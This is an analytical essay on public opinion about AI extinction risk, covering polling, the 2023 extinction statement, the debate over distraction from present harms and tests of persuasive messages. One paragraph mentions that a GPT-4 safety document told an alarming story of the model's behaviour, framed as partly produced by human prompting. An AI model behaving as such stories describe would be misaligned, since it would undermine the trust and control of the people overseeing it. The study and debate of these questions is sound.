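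Small changes of phrasing mattered much less. Critics complained that YouGov's first question about AI ending humanity had primed people to worry. YouGov then moved the question, screened out anyone who thought the outcome impossible, and got 46% again. When the question named no cause, only 43% were concerned about human extinction, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI or by nuclear weapons. As in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, naming a specific cause seems to have made people take the disaster more seriously.

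### Whether people meant their percentages

The public's median estimate of 15% was three times the 5% that AI researchers gave the same year, even though the public was asked a narrower question, about extinction alone and only up to 2100. If both numbers can be taken at face value, ordinary Americans already thought the risk was large but gave it little priority. In the same June poll, 68% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI.

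But people who rarely use probabilities may give inflated ones. Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents might not grasp what their percentages implied, and the Forecasting Research Institute found evidence of this. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 30 million.

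If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk is worth $200,000 to each person under the first answer and 33 cents under the second. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's notice of its tournament report, disagreed about which question format had distorted the answers. Percentages may push people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of very rare events may lower their estimates. An institute employee expected the format to affect experts less, since most had already thought about the subject, but nobody in the discussion could cite a test of that.

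So the 15% figure is poor evidence that Americans believed in the risk of extinction as firmly as AI researchers did. The evidence on how much priority they gave AI is better, because it doesn't require people to reason about probabilities. People can say fairly reliably whether something bothers them from day to day, and in 2023 AI mostly didn't bother them.

### What one sentence could achieve

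Among politicians and journalists, the statement did roughly what the center had hoped, and extinction from AI became a respectable thing to worry about. *AI 14 a very good sentence*, a newsletter from that week, noted that nobody laughed when the question came up again at the White House. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted to reassure people that the government was looking at the issue very carefully. A majority of Americans agreed with the statement within days of its release.

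The sentence does not explain how AI could cause extinction, which left readers to supply a mechanism from films or from nowhere. One respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. An explanation would have helped that person, but it would hardly have changed the headline figure. The comments about human control and incapable machines came from at most 13.8% of those who disagreed. Winning over every such person would have raised national agreement by

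$$0.138 \times 26\% \approx 3.6 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A mechanism might have done more for the people who already agreed, by giving them a reason to care.

The statement's failure to propose a remedy was probably the more serious omission. Respondents could agree that something should be a global priority without giving anything up, and voters who agreed had nothing specific to demand from their member of Congress. Executives could sign and go back to building larger models without breaking any promise. Krueger told the Canadian members of parliament that the world was still not taking the necessary steps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public, concludes that talking to people directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that its authors think is needed.

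In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that is only slightly longer than the 2023 sentence, but it includes a demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. More than 130,000 people have signed.

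## The dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* appeared in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine leads governments to race each other to develop it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities go unheard. The editorial called for the coming British AI summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quoted this request and complained that the editorial dismissed the larger risk without engaging with it.

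Alex Hanna, who studies the labor behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender made this charge more forcefully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. In their view, AI companies publish inflated reports about their models, people who fear AI cite those reports as evidence, and regulators end up preparing for imaginary scenarios. They compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" and say the models produce fluent text without understanding it. That comparison dates from the time of GPT-4, and progress in AI can undermine it, but the harms they list, such as arrests over faulty face matches, are real however capable AI becomes.

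In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that extinction warnings might distract from present harms because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people copy each other in deciding what to pay attention to. Rules written for superintelligence may also be poorly suited to other problems. For instance, limiting the open release of models might help prevent a runaway system but make it harder to keep AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

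### What extinction headlines did to readers

If extinction warnings distract individual readers, people who have just read some should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with three online experiments on Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

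Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's covered immediate harms, and the third's covered benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each outcome within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

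The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
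| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines modestly raised concern about existential harm. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not moving. When Study 3 repeated the capability question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the correction. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realized that the "capability" measure was muddled because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, so they separated likelihood from impact in the later studies.

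Five of the six results for immediate harms are rises, though only the one in Study 1 survived the correction. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which is what the critics would predict. It was highly significant before the correction and narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 after it, at 0.051. The correction matters here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, about

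$$69 \times 0.05 \approx 3.5$$

results would look significant by chance. Study 3 asked about impact again, with more people, and found a small rise that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, however, and they made up half of Study 2, so British readers may have reacted differently.

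Participants in Study 3 thought existential harms were much less likely than immediate ones but, oddly, rated their impact, if they happened, about the same. Perhaps they had already given job losses and misinformation 8 or 9 out of 10, which left no room on the scale for something thousands of times worse. Warnings that rely on the size of the loss may have the same problem outside a survey.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few extinction headlines does not make someone care less about present harms a few minutes later, but they provide little evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. They also could not test competition for space, because the control group read nothing. On a front page, an extinction story would often take the place of one about present harms such as wrongful arrests. Similarly, a legislative committee with time for three hearings on AI has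 to leave some topics out, even if its members care about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, likewise concludes that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

### The attention of governments and funders

The critics' best example is the British summit of November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced the summit the next month. This is fairly close to what Nature's editors feared, since three executives helped put a subject on a government's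 agenda before most other people could comment.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that the summit and a parallel G7 process left a "visibility gap" around documented harms. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. The review shows how many harms the summit could have discussed, but not that talk of extinction led officials to leave them out.

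People who work on present harms also complain about money and recruitment. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an account of the two camps, reports their view that the camp focused on extinction is better organized, recruits more students and places sympathizers in influential jobs. That camp disputes that there is an imbalance.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the charge of distraction into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion toward the future, and politicians who legislate for the future. For each effect, the paper examines whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote it works for the Future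 of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

Swoboda and colleagues think the causal claim is the weakest part of the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, but by playing down the dangers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered present harms including bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They think it is natural for a global summit to focus on global dangers, much as climate summits do not focus on local air pollution. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction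 risk.

The laws passed to address present harms are good evidence against the claim that governments have abandoned the issue. A critic can still reply that governments would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and we can't tell from the laws that passed how many others might have. The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is therefore plausible for particular events, such as the summit, but unproven for policy in general.

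### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price thought the editorial had a more basic fault. Price and Connelly replied to it within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price developed the argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). "Big bang, low bar" is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price wanted a phrase as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation", so that people would notice when someone broke the rule.

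He illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, argued for hours that cold weather could make rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after a NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. If NASA had launched a shuttle every day, it could have expected to lose one in about 270 years at management's figure, or in about 100 days at the engineers' figure. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

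For a danger to eight billion people, Price proposes a far stricter standard, borrowed from commercial aviation, where about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk that would be acceptable. It means that a skeptic has to be extraordinarily confident. Suppose a skeptic is 99% sure that the worried researchers are talking nonsense, and accepts that if they are not, their median estimate of 5% is about right. The risk is then

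$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times the aviation figure. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls mainly on people who want to set the danger aside. Courts distribute the burden just as unevenly, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

Price names several limits to the *Challenger* comparison. The engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the systems that AI researchers worry about most. NASA also had procedures for hearing warnings, though these failed, while institutions for AI barely existed when he wrote.

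### Pascal's mugging

The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him $100. If you think there is a one in a billion chance that he will do it, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so apparently you should pay. If you refuse, he can raise the number of victims. If you follow a rule that gives more weight to bigger disasters, it seems that whoever makes the wildest claim can exploit you. The rule would also forbid almost any new technology.

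Price thinks the objection is reasonable but answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The stranger has none, while the people worried about AI include some of the field's leading scientists. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI anyway, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This seems right for most of the estimates in circulation. The researchers' median was 5%, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, a risk that would ground any airliner and is alarming without trillions of lives at stake. Price's answer is less convincing against someone who sincerely puts the risk at 1 in 30 million, as the median graduate did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. That is below the aviation figure, so such a person can ignore the danger without breaking Price's rule,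 but would have to explain why they are so much more confident than the forecasters that AI won't cause extinction.

Richards and colleagues raise a related objection, based on Pascal's original wager about hell. They argue that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, and debate becomes pointless. They point out that asteroids could also end humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on them. But Price's argument doesn't rely on infinite losses, and he says only that the risk deserves serious attention. That is compatible with the position of Richards and colleagues, who support some research on the risk but deny that it should be a global priority. The principle gives a government reason not to ignore AI extinction, but it doesn't determine how many of the government's three hearings should cover the subject.

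### Whether the warnings are marketing

Price notes that people with interests at stake often attack the motives of those who bring bad news. NASA's managers wanted to launch, so they had a reason to downplay the danger. AI executives have products to sell but stress how dangerous those products could become. Many critics find this suspicious, and Nature's editorial called the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand".

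Criticism of extinction warnings intensified in 2026. In May, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted Bender, who called the companies' alarms part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Richard Seymour then argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings had not hurt business, because a technology that could destroy humanity also looks worth an enormous investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) joked that AI able to wipe out civilization could surely handle some work emails, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

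Critics disagree about what the companies are trying to achieve. Nature's editors thought doomsday talk weakened the case for regulation. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the most popular theory is now that companies *want* regulation, so that only a few well-connected firms may build AI. If a company lobbied for strict licenses, that would support the second theory and count against Nature's.

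A sincere warning and an advertisement can use the same words, so better evidence comes from what people said before they had anything to sell, whether people with nothing to sell agree, and what speakers have given up. Alexander, who thinks the theories that extinction warnings are marketing are clearly false, offers evidence of each kind. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In Grace's 2024 survey, now published, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company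 worth $3 billion, so an AI company can evidently attract investors without warning of extinction.

Coxon also described executives who sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Someone using extinction warnings as advertising would presumably sound more alarmed in public. This is one former employee's testimony, but Marcus, a sharp critic of extinction claims, thinks Coxon was in a position to know what colleagues believed (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, 2026).

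Some evidence supports the other side. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a safety document that included an alarming story about the model's behavior, which writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have since retold. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behavior. The omission made the model seem more independent than it was. It could have been careless, and one case cannot establish a pattern, but outsiders can check such reports against the full record of a test, unlike claims about an executive's state of mind.

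In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar and colleagues demanded that executives who think the danger is near shut down their data centers. No company has done so. But this does not prove that the executives are lying about their fears, as even terrified executives might refuse to shut down when their rivals would carry on.

On balance, the evidence fits sincere belief better than invention. Several critics in 2026 accepted this and changed the accusation. Marcus grants that people at some of these companies believe AI could kill everyone, but argues that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. Serazio says that a warning can be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". This version is harder to refute with stories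 about Amodei in 2013, because it concerns the effect of the warnings rather than the motive. It does need evidence that warnings bring in money. Comparing companies whose leaders warn with companies whose leaders don't is difficult, because some of the companies that warn also make the best models.

A few people have changed their minds about the danger itself. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues report that by 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.

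One version of the charge treats even a company's support for a pause as promotion, so no company statement could count as a warning. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes this and advises readers to treat such statements only as a way to manufacture public trust.

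In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explain what their products are good for, and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. This advice is reasonable for a company that thinks its products are safe, but a company that believes there is a 10% chance of disaster would be hiding a hazard by following it, like a drug maker that leaves side effects off the label. Its leaders therefore have to warn the public, though many listeners will discount the warnings because the leaders own shares in the company. Former employees are easier to believe, but they lose access to the newest systems when they leave.

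## Tests of which messages and arguments move people

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans want to act. Extinction ranked last of six themes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses this result to argue against building a popular movement on existential risk. But other studies have found that people often become more worried after going through the whole argument.

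### Six themes in competition

Seismic surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. It had written 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

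Survey researchers call this maximum difference scaling. They use it because people who rate messages separately tend to give high marks to nearly everything. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. In the invented tally below, ten people see the same four messages.

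| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain large gaps. Messages about jobs had the highest average, followed closely by messages about children. All three messages about children did well, while results for other themes depended more on the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth.

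The scores in the table always add up to zero because every "best" comes with a "worst". The table could look the same whether all ten people found all four messages gripping or all four dull. Last place therefore shows only that people would rather act on something else, not that a warning of extinction fails to move them. Separate ratings can produce scores that are closer together. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychology research for a general audience, had people rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, and the rest scored close together.

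Picking a message is also much easier than acting on it. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So jobs, the winning theme, might produce few petitions. Children may be the safer theme for campaigners, since people in both parties worry about them and already expect the government to protect them.

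Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that without it the average for its theme would have been about zero. Better-written messages might similarly have raised the score for existential risk, though it would have needed a larger improvement to reach zero.

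Two of the four people who wrote the paper work for Seismic and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State, so they have a professional interest in advice that campaigns can use. But they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them, so this was not obviously the result they hoped for. A bigger problem now is that they did their fieldwork eleven months before Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's resignation put extinction by AI in the national news, and the ranking may have changed since.

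### Three proposed explanations

The paper gives three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. According to its limitations section, all three are inferences from research on other subjects. The message test recorded which messages people chose but not why, though the pattern of choices fits some explanations better than others.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of our mortality causes anxiety, which we control by defending our self-esteem and our culture's view of the world. Supporting research covers, for instance, how people who have been reminded of death judge someone who violates their cultural values and how they respond to brands. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a reader who sees "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will notice the message and then find a reason to dismiss it.

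Seismic did not measure anxiety or defensiveness, and its ranking fits this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death, yet they ranked above messages about extinction. Messages about children ranked near the top, even though the focus groups connected that theme with teenagers who had died by suicide. Experiments on frightening messages also count against it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports a test on 1,200 Americans in which fear and the credibility of the message were among the main things that raised perceived risk. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also made readers slightly more concerned. Some readers may well react defensively, but on average they don't seem to.

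The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can manage doubles every six months. After five years, which is ten doublings, it can do tasks of

$$1 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ hours},$$

or about half a year of full-time work. Someone who sees the first doubling add one hour, and expects every later half-year to add one more, will predict 11 hours. Experiments since the 1970s have found errors of this kind, even among highly educated people who know about the bias. It could easily make a forecast of superhuman AI within a few years sound absurd.

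However, Seismic did not ask anyone for a forecast, and a one-sentence warning doesn't require readers to extrapolate a curve. If poor extrapolation were the main obstacle, telling people that the danger is close should help. Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang tested this for job loss in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they randomly assigned people to read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The people who read the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. Extinction may be different, but this result gives some reason to doubt that shorter timelines alone will frighten the public.

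The third explanation, the lack of a personal reference point, seems the most plausible. Most people have had a job or worried about a child, but nobody has lived through a takeover by machines. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it to themselves, though this finding is about memory and does not establish that personal messages are more persuasive.

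Even here, the results don't fit perfectly. Respondents aged 65 and over were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, though most are presumably retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of relatives or found these harms easy to picture. Seismic's test can't show whether people respond to a harm because it would affect them or because they can imagine it.

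A better test is to make a remote risk personal. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine* with two subjects other than AI risk. In the first experiment, on science funding, some of the 1,007 participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives, in which cuts to training grants meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. An AI system supplied an opening based on their circumstances and suggested ways to continue. Other participants read a professionally written story about science funding, or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, replaced the cuts with a cyberattack on satellites.

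Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer than reading someone else's, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The effects on policy opinions were less consistent. Compared with reading, writing raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but raised support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was small enough to be chance.

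Messages can make an unfamiliar risk feel personal, and this sometimes changes what people want the government to do. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, which is encouraging for anyone trying to explain AI risk. Extinction may be harder to write about in this way, because the participants imagined their lives after a cyberattack, and no one would be alive after an extinction.

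### Whether extinction seems worse than losing most of humanity

The argument that existential risk deserves special priority usually depends on the future generations who would never exist, and most people don't seem to think about them unprompted. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Nearly everyone agrees that the first is best and the last is worst. The researchers wanted to know whether people see a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

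If we count only deaths, the first gap, between no catastrophe and the smaller one, is larger than the second, between the smaller catastrophe and the larger one. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the larger one kills 1.6 billion more. The second gap can be larger only if losing everything that survivors and their descendants would have done matters a great deal. Parfit thought it did and expected most people to disagree.

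He was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people, recruited largely through effective altruism, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of the question. The table shows how many of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order considered the second gap larger.

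| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

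The zebra and sterilization versions were meant to make people focus less on the victims. When nobody they sympathize with dies, more people notice that a species is about to go extinct, although the American increase for sterilization narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding a few sentences about the long term doubled the share in both countries. The utopia version raised it further by describing a future without war, crime or sadness for as long as humanity survives.

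The word "extinction" therefore conveys less than campaigners suppose. Bostrom and Ord use it to mean the loss of the entire future, but most readers probably take it to mean a very large number of deaths. Adding a reminder about the future should help, though half of the Britons and most of the Americans who read one still considered the first gap larger. The utopia version is harder to use in practice because participants had to accept its future as given, and a skeptical public might not. Some enthusiasts also cite roughly the same future as a reason to build advanced AI quickly.

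These results do not explain why extinction lost to jobs. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of Americans said human extinction would be bad, and on average people felt strongly that it should be prevented. Someone who thinks killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing 80% of humanity should still find extinction far worse than a wave of unemployment. The explanation must have more to do with how likely or manageable people think extinction is, or with how they set priorities.

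### What happens when people hear the whole argument

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses a phrase almost identical to the book's title as its example of a message that people will reject. Six months after the book came out, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend its claim at length.

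*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. The speaker talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models, because they learn from human writing, understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

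Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between ranges such as "40–60%" and "60–80%" and the median could only move in large steps. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 73% to 85%.

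People less familiar with the arguments were more likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had previously heard or read a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard or read a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that expertise makes an audience resistant, but the general pattern makes sense, since someone who has already heard an argument several times has little reason to change their estimate on hearing it again.

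The study had no control group, so it is hard to know how much the argument itself contributed to the change. People who have just heard an hour about the danger may answer the repeated question the way they think the speaker wants. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 had no matched answer to the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second survey, the average change is too high. The speaker and the moderator also ran the survey and wrote the paper.

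The newcomers were also unusual. Their initial estimates were about as high as everyone else's, so they were worried before they knew much about the arguments. The event shows that an hour of discussion can make such people somewhat more worried, but it doesn't show how the discussion would affect a random sample of voters.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch residents recruited through Prolific. Participants read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles. On average, 40% of participants also moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the list.

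That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were asked what might cause human extinction minutes after seeing something about AI causing it. Many of the other 60% kept AI where they had placed it before. These surveys had no control group either, and a reader of the Observatory's summary pointed out that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than the population. Still, they had signed up for a paid survey rather than a lecture on existential risk, so their responses are better evidence than the Harvard audience's about how people with no special interest in the subject react.

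In a more recent study with random assignment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks. The 97 readers who passed a comprehension test afterwards had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

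The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had changed people's views than if it had not, and those about testing were 37 times more probable. The result on losing control of AI, the central claim of the extinction argument, was inconclusive. This may be because the surveys used different statements about control before and after the reading, which adds noise. Or a frightening text may make people more negative about AI in general without convincing them of its main point.

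Participants got their packets at random, but the comparison for the Doomsday readers was again between the same people before and after, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The Oxford dissertation did include a control group, and in that test fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Support for regulation depended even more on telling people that regulation could work. This suggests that the 2023 extinction statement would have been more persuasive if it had named a remedy.

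We know very little about whether any of these changes last. The Harvard organizers did not follow up, and Hou and colleagues questioned everyone in a single session. The Observatory did not measure how long its effect lasted either, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted. If that held here, the 6.8 percentage point increase it found would shrink to about 3.4 points.

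Awareness of the risk can also build slowly. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to write down three possible causes of human extinction, without suggesting any. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent one. Many people must have picked up the idea and remembered it. But AI also became much more capable and familiar over the same period, so warnings can explain only part of the rise. The Observatory calls its method rough and trusts the upward trend more than the 24% figure.

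### Estimates can move while priorities stay put

The two bodies of evidence seem to conflict because they measure different things. Seismic had people choose between short messages as reasons to act. At Harvard and in the Observatory's surveys, people estimated a probability after hearing or reading much more. Suppose Dana, the invented survey respondent, raises her estimate of extinction from 3% to 15% after a talk. That would count as a success for the speaker. She could still choose the message about jobs over the one about extinction, because she has rent to pay and doesn't know what to do about a 15% chance that everyone dies.

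*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people do reason like this. Its questions cover extinction from any cause. In 2022, 63% of the Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In 2024, another group ranked eight issues by importance and put extinction sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. People could agree with the first question without giving anything up, much as with the 2023 extinction statement, while the second made them put some issues below others, as Seismic did.

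The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the top priority. The median American said 30%, and put the actual chance at 5%. A campaigner might conclude that either raising the estimate or lowering the threshold could make preventing extinction a priority.

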